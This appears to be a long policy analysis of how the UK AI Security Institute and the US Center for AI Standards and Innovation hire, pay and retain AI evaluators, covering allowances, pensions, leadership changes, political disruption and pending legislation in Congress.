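The UK's AI testers work inside a government department, unlike its metrologists, who work for a government-owned company. To compete with AI companies for staff, officials obtained exceptions to the ordinary civil service rules on hiring and pay.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in June 2023 to build a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The taskforce had 14 researchers when the government answered a parliamentary question that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. In February 2024, three months after the taskforce became an institute, UKTN (2024) reported that AISI had 24 researchers and planned to triple that number by the end of the year.

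The institute's early recruits included people governments rarely attract, such as Chris Summerfield, a professor at Oxford, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that a main reason for joining was that coordination over AI is important and short of resources.

According to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, the first advertisements offered salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. A recruitment consultant told The Stack that it was realistic to expect people to move from industry, and that the security clearance they gained would later make them more valuable to companies. The institute therefore had the same problem as the bank regulators, whose staff could use what they had learned to get jobs in industry.

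In August 2024 AISI advertised for a senior research scientist on a contract described as "Temporary (not fair and open)", meaning that the appointment fell outside the open competition that civil service jobs normally require. The successful candidate could also come on loan or secondment. The job would last 12 to 24 months. Applicants had to be able to stay for at least a year and work at least four days a week, so an academic could keep one day for a university. Candidates who did not meet the nationality rules could ask about a secondment from their employer or another organisation.

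The minimum stay later doubled to 24 months in *Cyber Security researcher*, a job advertisement from after AISI changed its name in February 2025. A longer stay gives staff more time to make up for a slow start, which was a drawback of short loans at the National Science Foundation.

### Hiring without open competition

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can waive open competition under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it did this for AISI. AISI told the Commission in 2024 that AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying. AISI's department argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

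Departments normally need the Commission's approval for each exceptional appointment at senior pay levels. For AISI, the Commission tried "class approvals", which let the institute fill a set number of posts of an agreed type without seeking approval for each person. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its hires. The Commission began with a small number of posts, raised the limit once it trusted the reporting, and has since offered the method to other organisations. As a further safeguard, it publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (government director level) and above.

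Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said it had helped AISI without lowering standards, and AISI's Jade Leung said the process let the institute compete for people. Both were describing an arrangement they had designed. The account does not cover how long AISI took to hire or how long recruits stayed. Waiving competition can favour people the recruiters already know. AISI reduced that risk by advertising publicly, at least for the 2024 post, and by setting a coding test and a take-home technical test before the later interviews.

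The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 33 people across government for April to September 2025. Fifteen of them joined AISI, all on 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 were on secondment, mostly lawyers lent to the competition regulator for a few months. The AISI posts included the heads of testing and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), the chief information security officer, and several engineers.

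If that half-year was typical and everyone served the full term, about 60 people would be on two-year terms at any time. AISI has somewhat more than 100 technical staff, so this might be more than half of them. The number could be higher, because the list leaves out people on lower pay and anyone whose name the Commission withholds. It could also be much lower if AISI hired unusually many people in those months or later moves them to longer contracts.

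The 15 appointments should end between roughly April and October 2027. Anyone could then check how many of these people still work at AISI. That count would be the first public measure of whether its recruits stay beyond their original terms.

### Half salary, half allowance

Base salaries for AISI's technical staff are tied to civil service pay bands, so the technical allowance let the government raise pay at AISI without changing the scale for others in the same grade. The allowance is also separate from the framework that sets pay for other government technologists.

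The base salaries rose during 2026. AISI was still advertising the old ones in April, but its later *Expression of Interest*, a call for researchers on the control of AI agents, lists the new ones.

| Level | Total pay | Old base | New base | New allowance | Employer's pension contribution on new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
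| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

Total pay did not change at any level. At level 7 the base went up by £5,835 and the allowance went down by £5,835, so a recruit takes home the same salary as before. The only gain is in the pension, because the employer contributes 28.97 per cent of the base alone. On the old base that came to

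0.2897 × £68,770 ≈ £19,900 a year.

If the whole salary counted, the contribution would be

0.2897 × £145,000 ≈ £42,000.

The new base raises the actual contribution to about £21,600, which still leaves a gap of about £20,400 a year. These sums are only a rough guide to what a person loses, because the civil service scheme pays a pension based on salary and service, not the contributions themselves.

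Promotion from level 6 to level 7 raises pay by £10,000 to £20,000 but adds nothing to the pension, because both levels have the same base salary. The employer's pension contribution is also smallest relative to pay for the most senior technical staff. It is worth 15 per cent of total pay at level 7, compared with 29 per cent for an ordinary civil servant with no allowance.

This design suits people who plan to leave. Someone on a two-year appointment probably cares more about a cash allowance now than about a pension in thirty years. A pension that builds up on the full salary would matter more to someone deciding whether to stay for a decade. AISI might keep more of its long-serving specialists by offering a larger base and a smaller allowance, even with total pay unchanged, although the employer would have to pay more in pension contributions.

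By contrast, a report on civil service technologists that Quinn covered for the news site DIGIT proposed letting them give up employer pension contributions for a higher salary. At level 7, this would raise salaries by 15 per cent, to about £166,600, at no extra cost to the employer. That would still be only about 70 per cent of the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for comparable work.

Another criticism is that employers can withdraw allowances more easily than salary. The Home Office pays its digital staff a similar allowance, which it reviews regularly and can reduce or remove, normally with three months' notice (*What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?*). AISI reassures applicants that the technical allowance is part of their total salary, but its advertisements don't mention whether it could change. Under the Home Office's terms, a level 7 AISI researcher's pay could in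 principle fall from £145,000 to £74,605 within three months. Such a cut is unlikely, because most of the people affected would leave. A smaller but more realistic risk is that the allowance stays frozen while other pay rises. For example, the allowance fell by the full amount of the 2026 increase in base pay.

### The £145,000 ceiling

Level 7 already paid £145,000 in an April 2025 advertisement on Jobijoba, a job-listing site, and that salary has not changed since. The level 7 salary in 2024 is less clear, because the August advertisement covered only levels 5 and 6. Its top salary of £135,000 was also the highest in the first advertisements of November 2023, and it is still the maximum at level 6. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year over those three years, a salary of £135,000 would have to reach about £147,500 to keep its value.

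*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, converts £145,000 to about $195,000. That is almost the same as the top of CAISI's advertised range and about 61 per cent of the bottom of Anthropic's. The UK and US governments use quite different pay rules but have nearly the same pay limit.

Senior officials' pay helps explain why the ceiling is hard to raise. When AISI advertised for a director in June 2026, it offered £100,000 to £162,500. A director starting at the bottom of that range would earn less than a level 5 researcher. The department had offered £174,000 for the director general above that post, who would lead 500 staff, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. A 25% rise at level 7 would put a researcher's salary above the director general's. The government has accepted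 that specialists can earn more than some of their managers, as a dual ladder is meant to allow, but not that they can earn more than a director general.

High pay at AISI does not depend on a management title. Some engineers on the Commission's list were titled only "Research Engineer" or "Software Engineer" but were paid at the level of a government director. Other posts at similar pay do involve leadership, and the senior research scientist of 2024 had to supervise others. AISI has no outside panel like the one that judges individual merit promotions in the research councils, so specialists' levels depend on its own interviews and appraisals.

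The institute does not seem satisfied with these arrangements. In 2026 AISI advertised for a pay and reward lead, on a salary of £44,620, to work on the technical allowance, retention and proposals for senior pay. The work includes "non-standard reward approaches", and the advertisement calls it a top priority for the director and the chief technical officer. The lead would collect market data and assemble the evidence for each senior pay case. The measures of success include clearer decisions on senior pay and "a robust and trusted evidence base". The role suggests that AISI is not yet sure its allowances keep people. The advertisement does not give any senior salaries or indicate whether the Treasury would approve higher ones.

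### Headcount without turnover

| Date | Published figure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 researchers |
| February 2024 | 24 researchers |
| March 2026 | around 250 staff |
| May 2026 | roughly 100 employees |
| June 2026 | approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical |

The figures for 2026 disagree. The March figure comes from AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, another job advertisement, and the May figure comes from the New York Times, which may have counted only technical staff. The drop from 250 to 200 is harder to explain. A real loss of 50 people in three months would probably have made the news, so AISI may have counted secondees and contractors in only one of the figures, or rounded generously.

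Even if all 24 researchers from February 2024 had stayed, they would have made up less than a quarter of AISI's technical staff in June 2026. At least three-quarters of the technical team had therefore been at AISI for less than two years and four months, unless some moved into technical posts from elsewhere in the institute.

Neither AISI nor its parent department seems to have published a turnover rate or an average length of service for any year. These figures cannot be worked out from headcount alone, because a team can grow by the same amount with low or high turnover. If the technical team grew steadily from 24 to 100 between February 2024 and June 2026, with turnover of 10 per cent a year, about 12 people would have left and AISI would have hired about 88. With turnover of 40 per cent, about 50 would have left and it would have hired about 126.

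Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the allowances keep people, whether AISI retains staff better than a laboratory such as NPL, or whether its best test designers leave first. AISI itself could calculate separate departure rates for its strongest performers, because it requires feedback on each person from colleagues at all levels and has panels that compare ratings across teams. A few dozen departures would be too few to judge the effect of small changes in pay, but enough to notice if most of the leavers had been highly rated.

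Freedom of information requests might produce the basic figures, as they have for the Incubator for AI, a unit in the same department that builds AI tools for the civil service. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the incubator had 46 of a promised 70 employees in June 2025. It had spent £5 million of a £12 million budget in the previous financial year, and the department blamed recruitment delays.

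### The leaders who moved on

More is publicly known about senior staff. Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, moved up in 2025 to be the department's interim director general for AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Adam Beaumont replaced him after serving as chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

In mid-2026 AISI still listed Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer and Irving as chief scientist. By the end of November all three had left those posts. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. AISI's careers page also describes Yarin Gal, who had run one of its research teams, as a former research director.

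In the 2026 essay *Reflections on AISI*, Irving described leaving what had become a favourite job after two years to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. Irving planned to start a non-profit research organisation there and continue advising AISI. Leung stepped back from full-time work at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

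Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser, went to the non-profit Constellation Institute, where he manages a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. While at AISI, he and a colleague developed a course on advanced AI that more than 400 civil servants took, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

None of these known moves was to an AI company, which counts somewhat in AISI's favour. But prominent leaders announce where they are going and engineers usually don't, so engineers might have left for much higher salaries at companies such as Anthropic without any public record. People who resign also seldom blame pay in public, so pay may have contributed to the departures attributed to family reasons, although nothing in these cases suggests that it did.

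Irving and Leung both stayed on part-time after leaving their posts, so AISI has kept some of their knowledge. An adviser can explain why an old test was designed as it was, but can't supervise the people who run the next one. Leung took on a second job in August 2025, when the prime minister made her his adviser on AI, so AISI had lost some of its chief technology officer's time a year before she stepped back.

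AISI has begun to ask its leaders for longer commitments. The director's post advertised in June has an expected stay of three years, though this binds neither side. AISI also searched publicly for a successor to Irving. In October its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* had eight listings, including an open call for a research director. In November the careers page had no open technical roles, which might reflect a full team, a pause in hiring or the recent change of ministry.

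### The case for the model

AISI has hired people who would not usually be expected to join a government. Many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty", according to an article reprinted in The Star. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In April 2026, AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It was the only government body outside the United States with access.

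The pay system probably deserves part of the credit, but so does AISI's overall funding. AISI has had £360 million from the government, while CAISI has about $10 million this year. Comparing AISI with the Incubator for AI, which fell far short of its hiring target, does not isolate the effect of AISI's allowances or hiring exceptions, because the two units had different missions and different reputations among researchers.

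Irving argues that AISI met less friction from the rest of government over time because good results persuaded officials to allow it more freedom, which led to further results. The Commission describes the same process in hiring, where careful reporting earned a larger allowance of exceptions. A new evaluation body might obtain more by starting with modest requests and keeping good records than by demanding a full exemption at the outset.

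Irving also came to see the research itself as a reason to work outside the companies. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most useful safety research needed a company's access and scale, a view he later called "a bad take". He argues that some work needs full access to the newest models, but that companies pursue a fairly narrow range of ideas and independent groups can try others. This argument helps AISI recruit, but non-profits can use it too, and Irving is leaving to start one.

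All of this is evidence that AISI can attract people who do good work. It is weaker evidence of retention, because a body can produce excellent results with people who stay two years, as long as it can keep replacing them. AISI competes for replacements with the companies and with the non-profits that its former staff are now building.

### Dependence on the government and the companies

AISI's special terms also depend on politics. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum. He said that a new department takes about 12 months to settle, or three generations of the most advanced models, according to Computer Weekly. AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates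 government, according to its *AI Security Institute* page. The Commission had granted AISI's allowance of hiring exceptions to the old department, so the allowance presumably had to be transferred or renegotiated during the move.

The most direct criticism of the institute's independence is that many of its staff come from the companies it tests. Irving and Leung had both worked at OpenAI, and AISI recruits at the leading companies. These recruits know how models are built and where developers may have cut corners, but they also have former colleagues, and perhaps future employers, at those companies. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, dealt with the financial part of this problem by selling an early stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Few engineers could afford to do the same, and a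 rule that forced them to sell shares would in practice lower their pay further.

Staff loans between governments avoid this difficulty. Transformer reported that Britain and the United States agreed in 2025 to exchange staff between AISI and CAISI. A British evaluator on loan to CAISI would learn how another public body tests the same models without forming ties to the companies that make them.

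The companies also control what AISI can test. AISI has no regulatory power and receives no information about how the leading models are trained. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another member replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access to both models for anyone who was not a US citizen. Three months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

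AISI's advertisement for a director asks for someone who can secure the developers' cooperation while keeping the institute independent. The institute has little leverage over developers, and losing access to their models would hurt retention as well as testing. Early access to unreleased models is one of the main benefits that AISI promises recruits, along with computing power, freedom to choose research and the chance to publish. If that access ended, a researcher who accepted £145,000 partly to study the newest models could see them before release only by joining the companies that build them, which pay several times as much.

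## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI had to obtain its exceptions to civil service rules one at a time. CAISI, its American counterpart, inherited most of its flexibility when the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, where managers have set pay within broad bands since 1988. CAISI's difficult start suggests that flexible pay rules are not enough to hold a team of evaluators together. Its mandate and directors have kept changing, while its budget has stayed the same.

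### Ten million dollars a year

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Those names come from *US AI Safety Institute*, an EA Crux Project reference page that is less reliable than an official record.

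CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual funding, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

If every employee earned $197,200, the highest salary CAISI advertised in early 2026, and benefits and overheads added a third, each person would cost about $263,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 38 people and leave nothing for computing. Raising everyone's pay by 10 per cent would then mean cutting three or four posts. NIST's rules let managers pay evaluators more, but with a fixed budget they can do so only by employing fewer of them.

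### The threat to new staff in 2025

In February 2025 the second Trump administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explains that these employees are typically in their first year or two in the job, and agencies can dismiss them easily. Fortune (2025) reported planned cuts at NIST affecting up to 500 of about 3,400 staff. Axios' February article *Scoop* gave a figure of 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and said the cuts would gut the AI institute. Kelly had left earlier that month, and the institute's staff took no part in the international AI summit in Paris.

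The cuts that followed in March were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff and 42 of them from the offices that run the government's semiconductor programme. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that NIST fired them even though a federal court in California had just ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire people.

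Neither report gives a separate figure for the AI institute. Subtracting the semiconductor staff leaves 31 people, so the institute lost at most 31 in that round. None of the 31 were technical staff, so it probably lost few evaluators or none.

NIST's scientists and engineers were easier to dismiss than most federal employees because they served three years of probation instead of the usual one. NIST (2012) confirmed the longer period, which began with its 1988 trial. A physicist who joined in mid-2022 was still on probation in February 2025, but would have finished it under the one-year rule. The longer rule made little difference to the AI institute at that point, because the institute was only 15 months old and most of its recruits would have been in their first year anyway. Its main effect came later, since a scientist who joined in April 2024 could stay on probation until April 2027,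 through two more years of political change.

The original rules allowed NIST to end an employee's probation early, after the first year. Doing this for a good test designer would have cost NIST nothing, and in 2025 it might have been worth more than a pay rise.

The March dismissals also accounted for only about a tenth of the more than 700 people NIST lost in 2025, so most must have left in other ways, such as through the government's deferred resignation programme. Some presumably left because they expected worse. No public figures show how many of those who left worked at the AI institute.

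According to Lawfare, cuts at the AI institute were less surprising than cuts elsewhere at NIST, because the Biden administration had set it up to further its own approach, which focused on AI's risks. The Trump administration kept the institute but gave it a different purpose. When it became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." According to its careers page, CAISI then received seventeen tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, including national security evaluations and analysis of global competition in AI.

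Some of the work stayed almost the same after that change. An evaluator who measured models' hacking ability in 2024 could do the same in 2026 with better models. Someone who had joined to study social harms or to help set limits on companies kept the same salary and pay band, but their job had probably changed a great deal.

### Hiring resumes, then stops

CAISI recruited again from late 2025. Besides the two posts described earlier, the federal recruitment site USAJOBS listed a job evaluating AI systems in real workplaces. NIST offered it in pay bands IV and V, the two highest for scientists, and used direct-hire authority, so it did not have to give preference to military veterans. Like the Frontier Assessment post, the job could last up to four years.

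Applicants had to qualify through experience rather than education. Band IV required a year of specialised experience equivalent to grade 12 of the General Schedule. Band V required a year equivalent to grade 14, including leadership of AI teams and projects. NIST's flexible system therefore let CAISI hire experienced people directly into senior grades, but in this case, as on the Frontier Assessment team, someone without leadership experience could not reach the top band.

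The vacancy also carried a new risk because the recruit may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The decision depends on performance, the agency's needs and whether the appointment serves the goals of the agency or the government. A good employee loses the job if managers forget to certify them, whereas ordinary probation would let them stay. The organisation, which has struggled to keep a director, would have until March 2027 to certify someone who joined in March 2026.

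NIST published the centre's careers page on 3 February 2026. When NIST updated it on 30 September, the last day of the federal budget year, none of the six teams was hiring. The only opening was a research fellowship on the Applied Systems team, for which the National Academies run application rounds each February and August. NIST gave no reason for the pause. Full teams, a flat budget or the lack of a permanent director could each explain it. When CAISI is recruiting, it requires US citizenship and normally expects people to work in its Washington or San Francisco office, which excludes many of the researchers who build advanced AI.

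By November CAISI had also lost staff, according to ABC News, which did not give a number. A body with 38 people on four-year terms, with end dates spread evenly, loses nine or ten a year even if nobody resigns. If CAISI cannot replace people whose terms end, its headcount will fall.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him. The Daily Signal reported that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that he was replaced because the White House had only just realised he had worked for Anthropic.

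The next director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. According to MeriTalk, he had since spent nearly four years as a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit technology research organisation. Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting director. Raman, a former engineering dean, had taken office at NIST on 30 June. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. ABC News reported on 8 November that there was still no permanent director.

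Higher pay would not have prevented either change, since Burns was willing to serve and Fall, according to the department, was a caretaker. But both changes affect the people below them. Burns's removal shows engineers at Anthropic and similar companies, who have the experience CAISI needs, that they can lose a government job within days because of a past employer. That risk may not extend below the director, but a candidate comparing two offers can't be sure.

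The vacancy also weakens the personnel system. NIST replaced automatic pay rises with managers' judgement, so someone has to score the work, argue for a larger rise, extend a term appointment or sign the certificate at the end of a trial year. Team leaders can do some of this, but for the rest CAISI depends on an acting director who is also responsible for all of NIST.

### Publication and the reporting line

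On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing the hacking ability of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had restrained CAISI. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, and asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

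CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after that, in July. Both models are Chinese, so the order may have covered only American models at first, or officials may have allowed exceptions. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November, according to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research.

There are good reasons for secrecy. Criminals could learn from a public report which model can write working exploits, and companies share unreleased models on the understanding that their secrets will be kept. But the freedom to publish also partly makes up for a public scientist's lower salary. If AI evaluators gave up as much pay for that freedom as Stern's biologists did, about a quarter, a publishing ban would make a $197,200 job about as attractive as a $147,900 job without one. The estimate is shaky even for biologists, and some evaluators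 never expected to publish much. Still, no manager at NIST could offer a rise of nearly $50,000 to a scientist already at the top of the band.

A ban on publishing also makes promotion decisions harder, because outside reviewers can't assess a test designer whose reports are all secret. The designer also has less to show the next employer. This may encourage people to leave before their last public work looks dated.

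CAISI's line of command has also become less clear. Its careers page describes it as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

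Pay for performance works badly for staff if the White House sets an evaluator's priorities while NIST decides the evaluator's pay, because the people who rate the work may not have asked for it and may not even be allowed to see it.

### How much disruption pay can offset

In the model of Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the salary needed to keep an official is the outside offer multiplied by a discount factor, δ, which is lower when the official values the government job more. For a hypothetical evaluator paid $197,200 with a $400,000 offer from an AI company, the current salary is enough if δ is at most about 0.49.

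| Situation | δ | Salary needed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mission, early access to models, freedom to publish | 0.45 | $180,000 |
| No publication, but the work is otherwise the same | 0.60 | $240,000 |
| No publication, no settled mission and no permanent director | 0.80 | $320,000 |

In the first case, CAISI keeps the evaluator on ordinary pay. In the second, it needs a special salary of the kind Congress is considering. In the third, no salary in the bills before Congress would be enough. Higher pay can make up for some damage to the job, but the salary needed rises quickly because each loss of purpose or freedom makes the whole outside offer more attractive.

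Promotion is even more sensitive to instability because its rewards come later. If staff believe the centre has a 20 per cent chance each year of closing or changing beyond recognition, they would estimate that a promotion promised for five years' time has a 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, chance of still existing. A technical ladder that leads to a NIST Fellowship after 15 years would be worth very little to them. If the posts CAISI advertised are typical, most of its recent recruits are probably not on that ladder anyway, because they are on term appointments, which end after four years at most.

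CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mostly from decisions about its purpose and leadership, and NIST's flexible personnel system did not protect the center from them. Pay may well explain why some evaluators refuse to join, though.

### Four proposals in Congress

Lawmakers of both parties have proposed giving CAISI a basis in law, letting NIST pay some experts more, or changing how the government recruits them.

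| Proposal | Main effect on evaluators | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | 15 specially paid experts at CAISI | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Up to 30 specially paid experts across NIST | Referred to a Senate committee in February 2026 |
| AI Talent Act | Tests of skill and shared lists of candidates | Introduced in December 2025 |
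| Great American AI Act | A legal basis for CAISI | Draft released in June 2026 |

None of these bills appears to have become law by 5 December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to the official House record. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director within three months.

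The bill would let the Secretary appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals without following the usual laws on hiring, job classification and pay. Their basic pay could be as high as the vice president's official salary. That salary was $255,800 in late 2021 and has risen since, but it is still below $320,000, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range.

The special salaries are still good value. At the 2021 rate, 15 experts would cost $3.8 million a year in salary. At the present maximum of $197,200, they would cost about $3 million, so the special salaries add less than $900,000, or under 9 per cent of CAISI's current budget. If the extra pay kept even three or four of the people who can design and criticise a test, it would be worth more than most other uses of the money.

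Other provisions of the bill may matter as much to those people. The director would have a legal right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council, replacing an informal reporting line. The director could also publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to release anything it had shared. The centre could exchange staff with similar bodies in friendly countries, and Congress would get a yearly report on its talent shortages.

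These protections are weaker than they look. The director may publish but has no duty to, so a White House that wanted to prevent publication could still do so through its choice of director or by pressuring the director. The section expires five years after it becomes law, so an expert who joined in the third year could count on the special pay rules for only two more years. The bill also lets the Secretary study whether to move CAISI out of NIST. A move might give CAISI more independence, but staff could lose NIST's pay system unless Congress provided otherwise.

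The bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate legislation. At the committee's meeting in June, Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, along with removing the limit of 15 experts. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and he expected to settle the amount before a vote of the full House. The committee's chairman also wanted more money, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase.

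The House Science Committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. It also added, by voice vote, work on standards for AI agents, research on how to explain models' behaviour, and assessments of how far AI can do AI research by itself. The approved bill would therefore give CAISI more duties but no more experts. As of early December, the committee's page listed no later step.

### More experts, better tests and a larger bargain

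NIST can hire up to 15 critical technical experts outside the normal rules. Congress granted this power in 2022 for five years, so it expires in August 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Todd Young introduced with Democrat Maria Cantwell and two others, would raise the limit to 30 and extend the power to 30 December 2035.

The Senate version has the better time limit, because a recruit in 2027 would join a scheme with eight years left, compared with at most five under H.R. 9363. But its 30 posts would be for all of NIST, so CAISI would compete for them with laboratories in quantum physics, materials and other fields. H.R. 9363 reserves its 15 posts for the centre. The two bills amend different laws, and if both passed, CAISI could have its own 15 posts and a share of NIST's 30. Congress would first have to reconcile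 the bills, since each would create the centre under a different name.

S. 3952 would also tighten the rules for "temporary fellows", defined as people who work for an agency without being federal employees, such as contractors and consultants. An academic on loan who stays on a university's payroll would probably count. Before a fellow starts work on AI under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would both have to certify that the fellow will not do work reserved for government officials. The agency would send a copy of the certification to the White House budget office and to leaders of four congressional committees.

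Each year the agency's inspector general would count the fellows and check who paid them, what they did and which legal power the agency had used to bring them in. The audit would help with conflicts of interest because it would include, for example, a fellow whose salary comes from a university with a large contract from an AI company. It would not show whether fellows do good work, which NSF auditors kept asking. The paperwork would also be a greater burden for a centre with a few dozen people than for a large department, and it might discourage loans of only a few months.

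The AI Talent Act would set up teams in each agency to recruit technical staff, let agencies share lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment, and phase out over five years the automated questionnaires in which applicants rate themselves. Subject experts could design and run the skills tests, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan* (2025).

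CAISI would benefit somewhat from the act. Its evaluator vacancy asked for a CV of no more than two pages and four unscored short essays, and did not mention a technical test. AISI has set applicants a coding test and a take-home task. The act would help least with retention, because it does not raise pay or lengthen contracts. A better selection test might even increase departures, if the people who do best on it are those whom companies also want.

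Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the broader Great American AI Act in early June. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would write existing programmes into federal law and block many state AI laws for three years. CAISI is one of those programmes, and the draft also covers the safety of the most advanced models. One safety group immediately objected that the draft did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

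Tying CAISI to that bargain could help it, because companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to support the whole package. It could also hold CAISI back, because the argument over state laws has divided lawmakers for years, while the separate CAISI bill won every vote in committee. By mid-September dozens of AI bills were before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

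### Tours of duty or a permanent core

Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector. He argued that the government should therefore "recruit high-talented people to come for tours of duty", and that this takes money.

Short terms can attract engineers who would accept a large loss of income for two years but not for twenty, and many of AISI's recruits seem to have thought this way. Visitors from companies bring current knowledge. Short terms also suit an unstable employer, because someone who plans to leave in 2028 doesn't need to believe that CAISI will have the same purpose in 2035, and the government doesn't have to make a promise that a later administration could break.

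Tours of duty make a body very vulnerable to a pause in hiring. Suppose 40 people have evenly spaced start dates, nobody on a tour leaves early, and 10 per cent of the permanent team leaves each year.

| Staff who leave during a hiring pause | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on two-year terms | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone on four-year terms | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone permanent | 2 | 4 |

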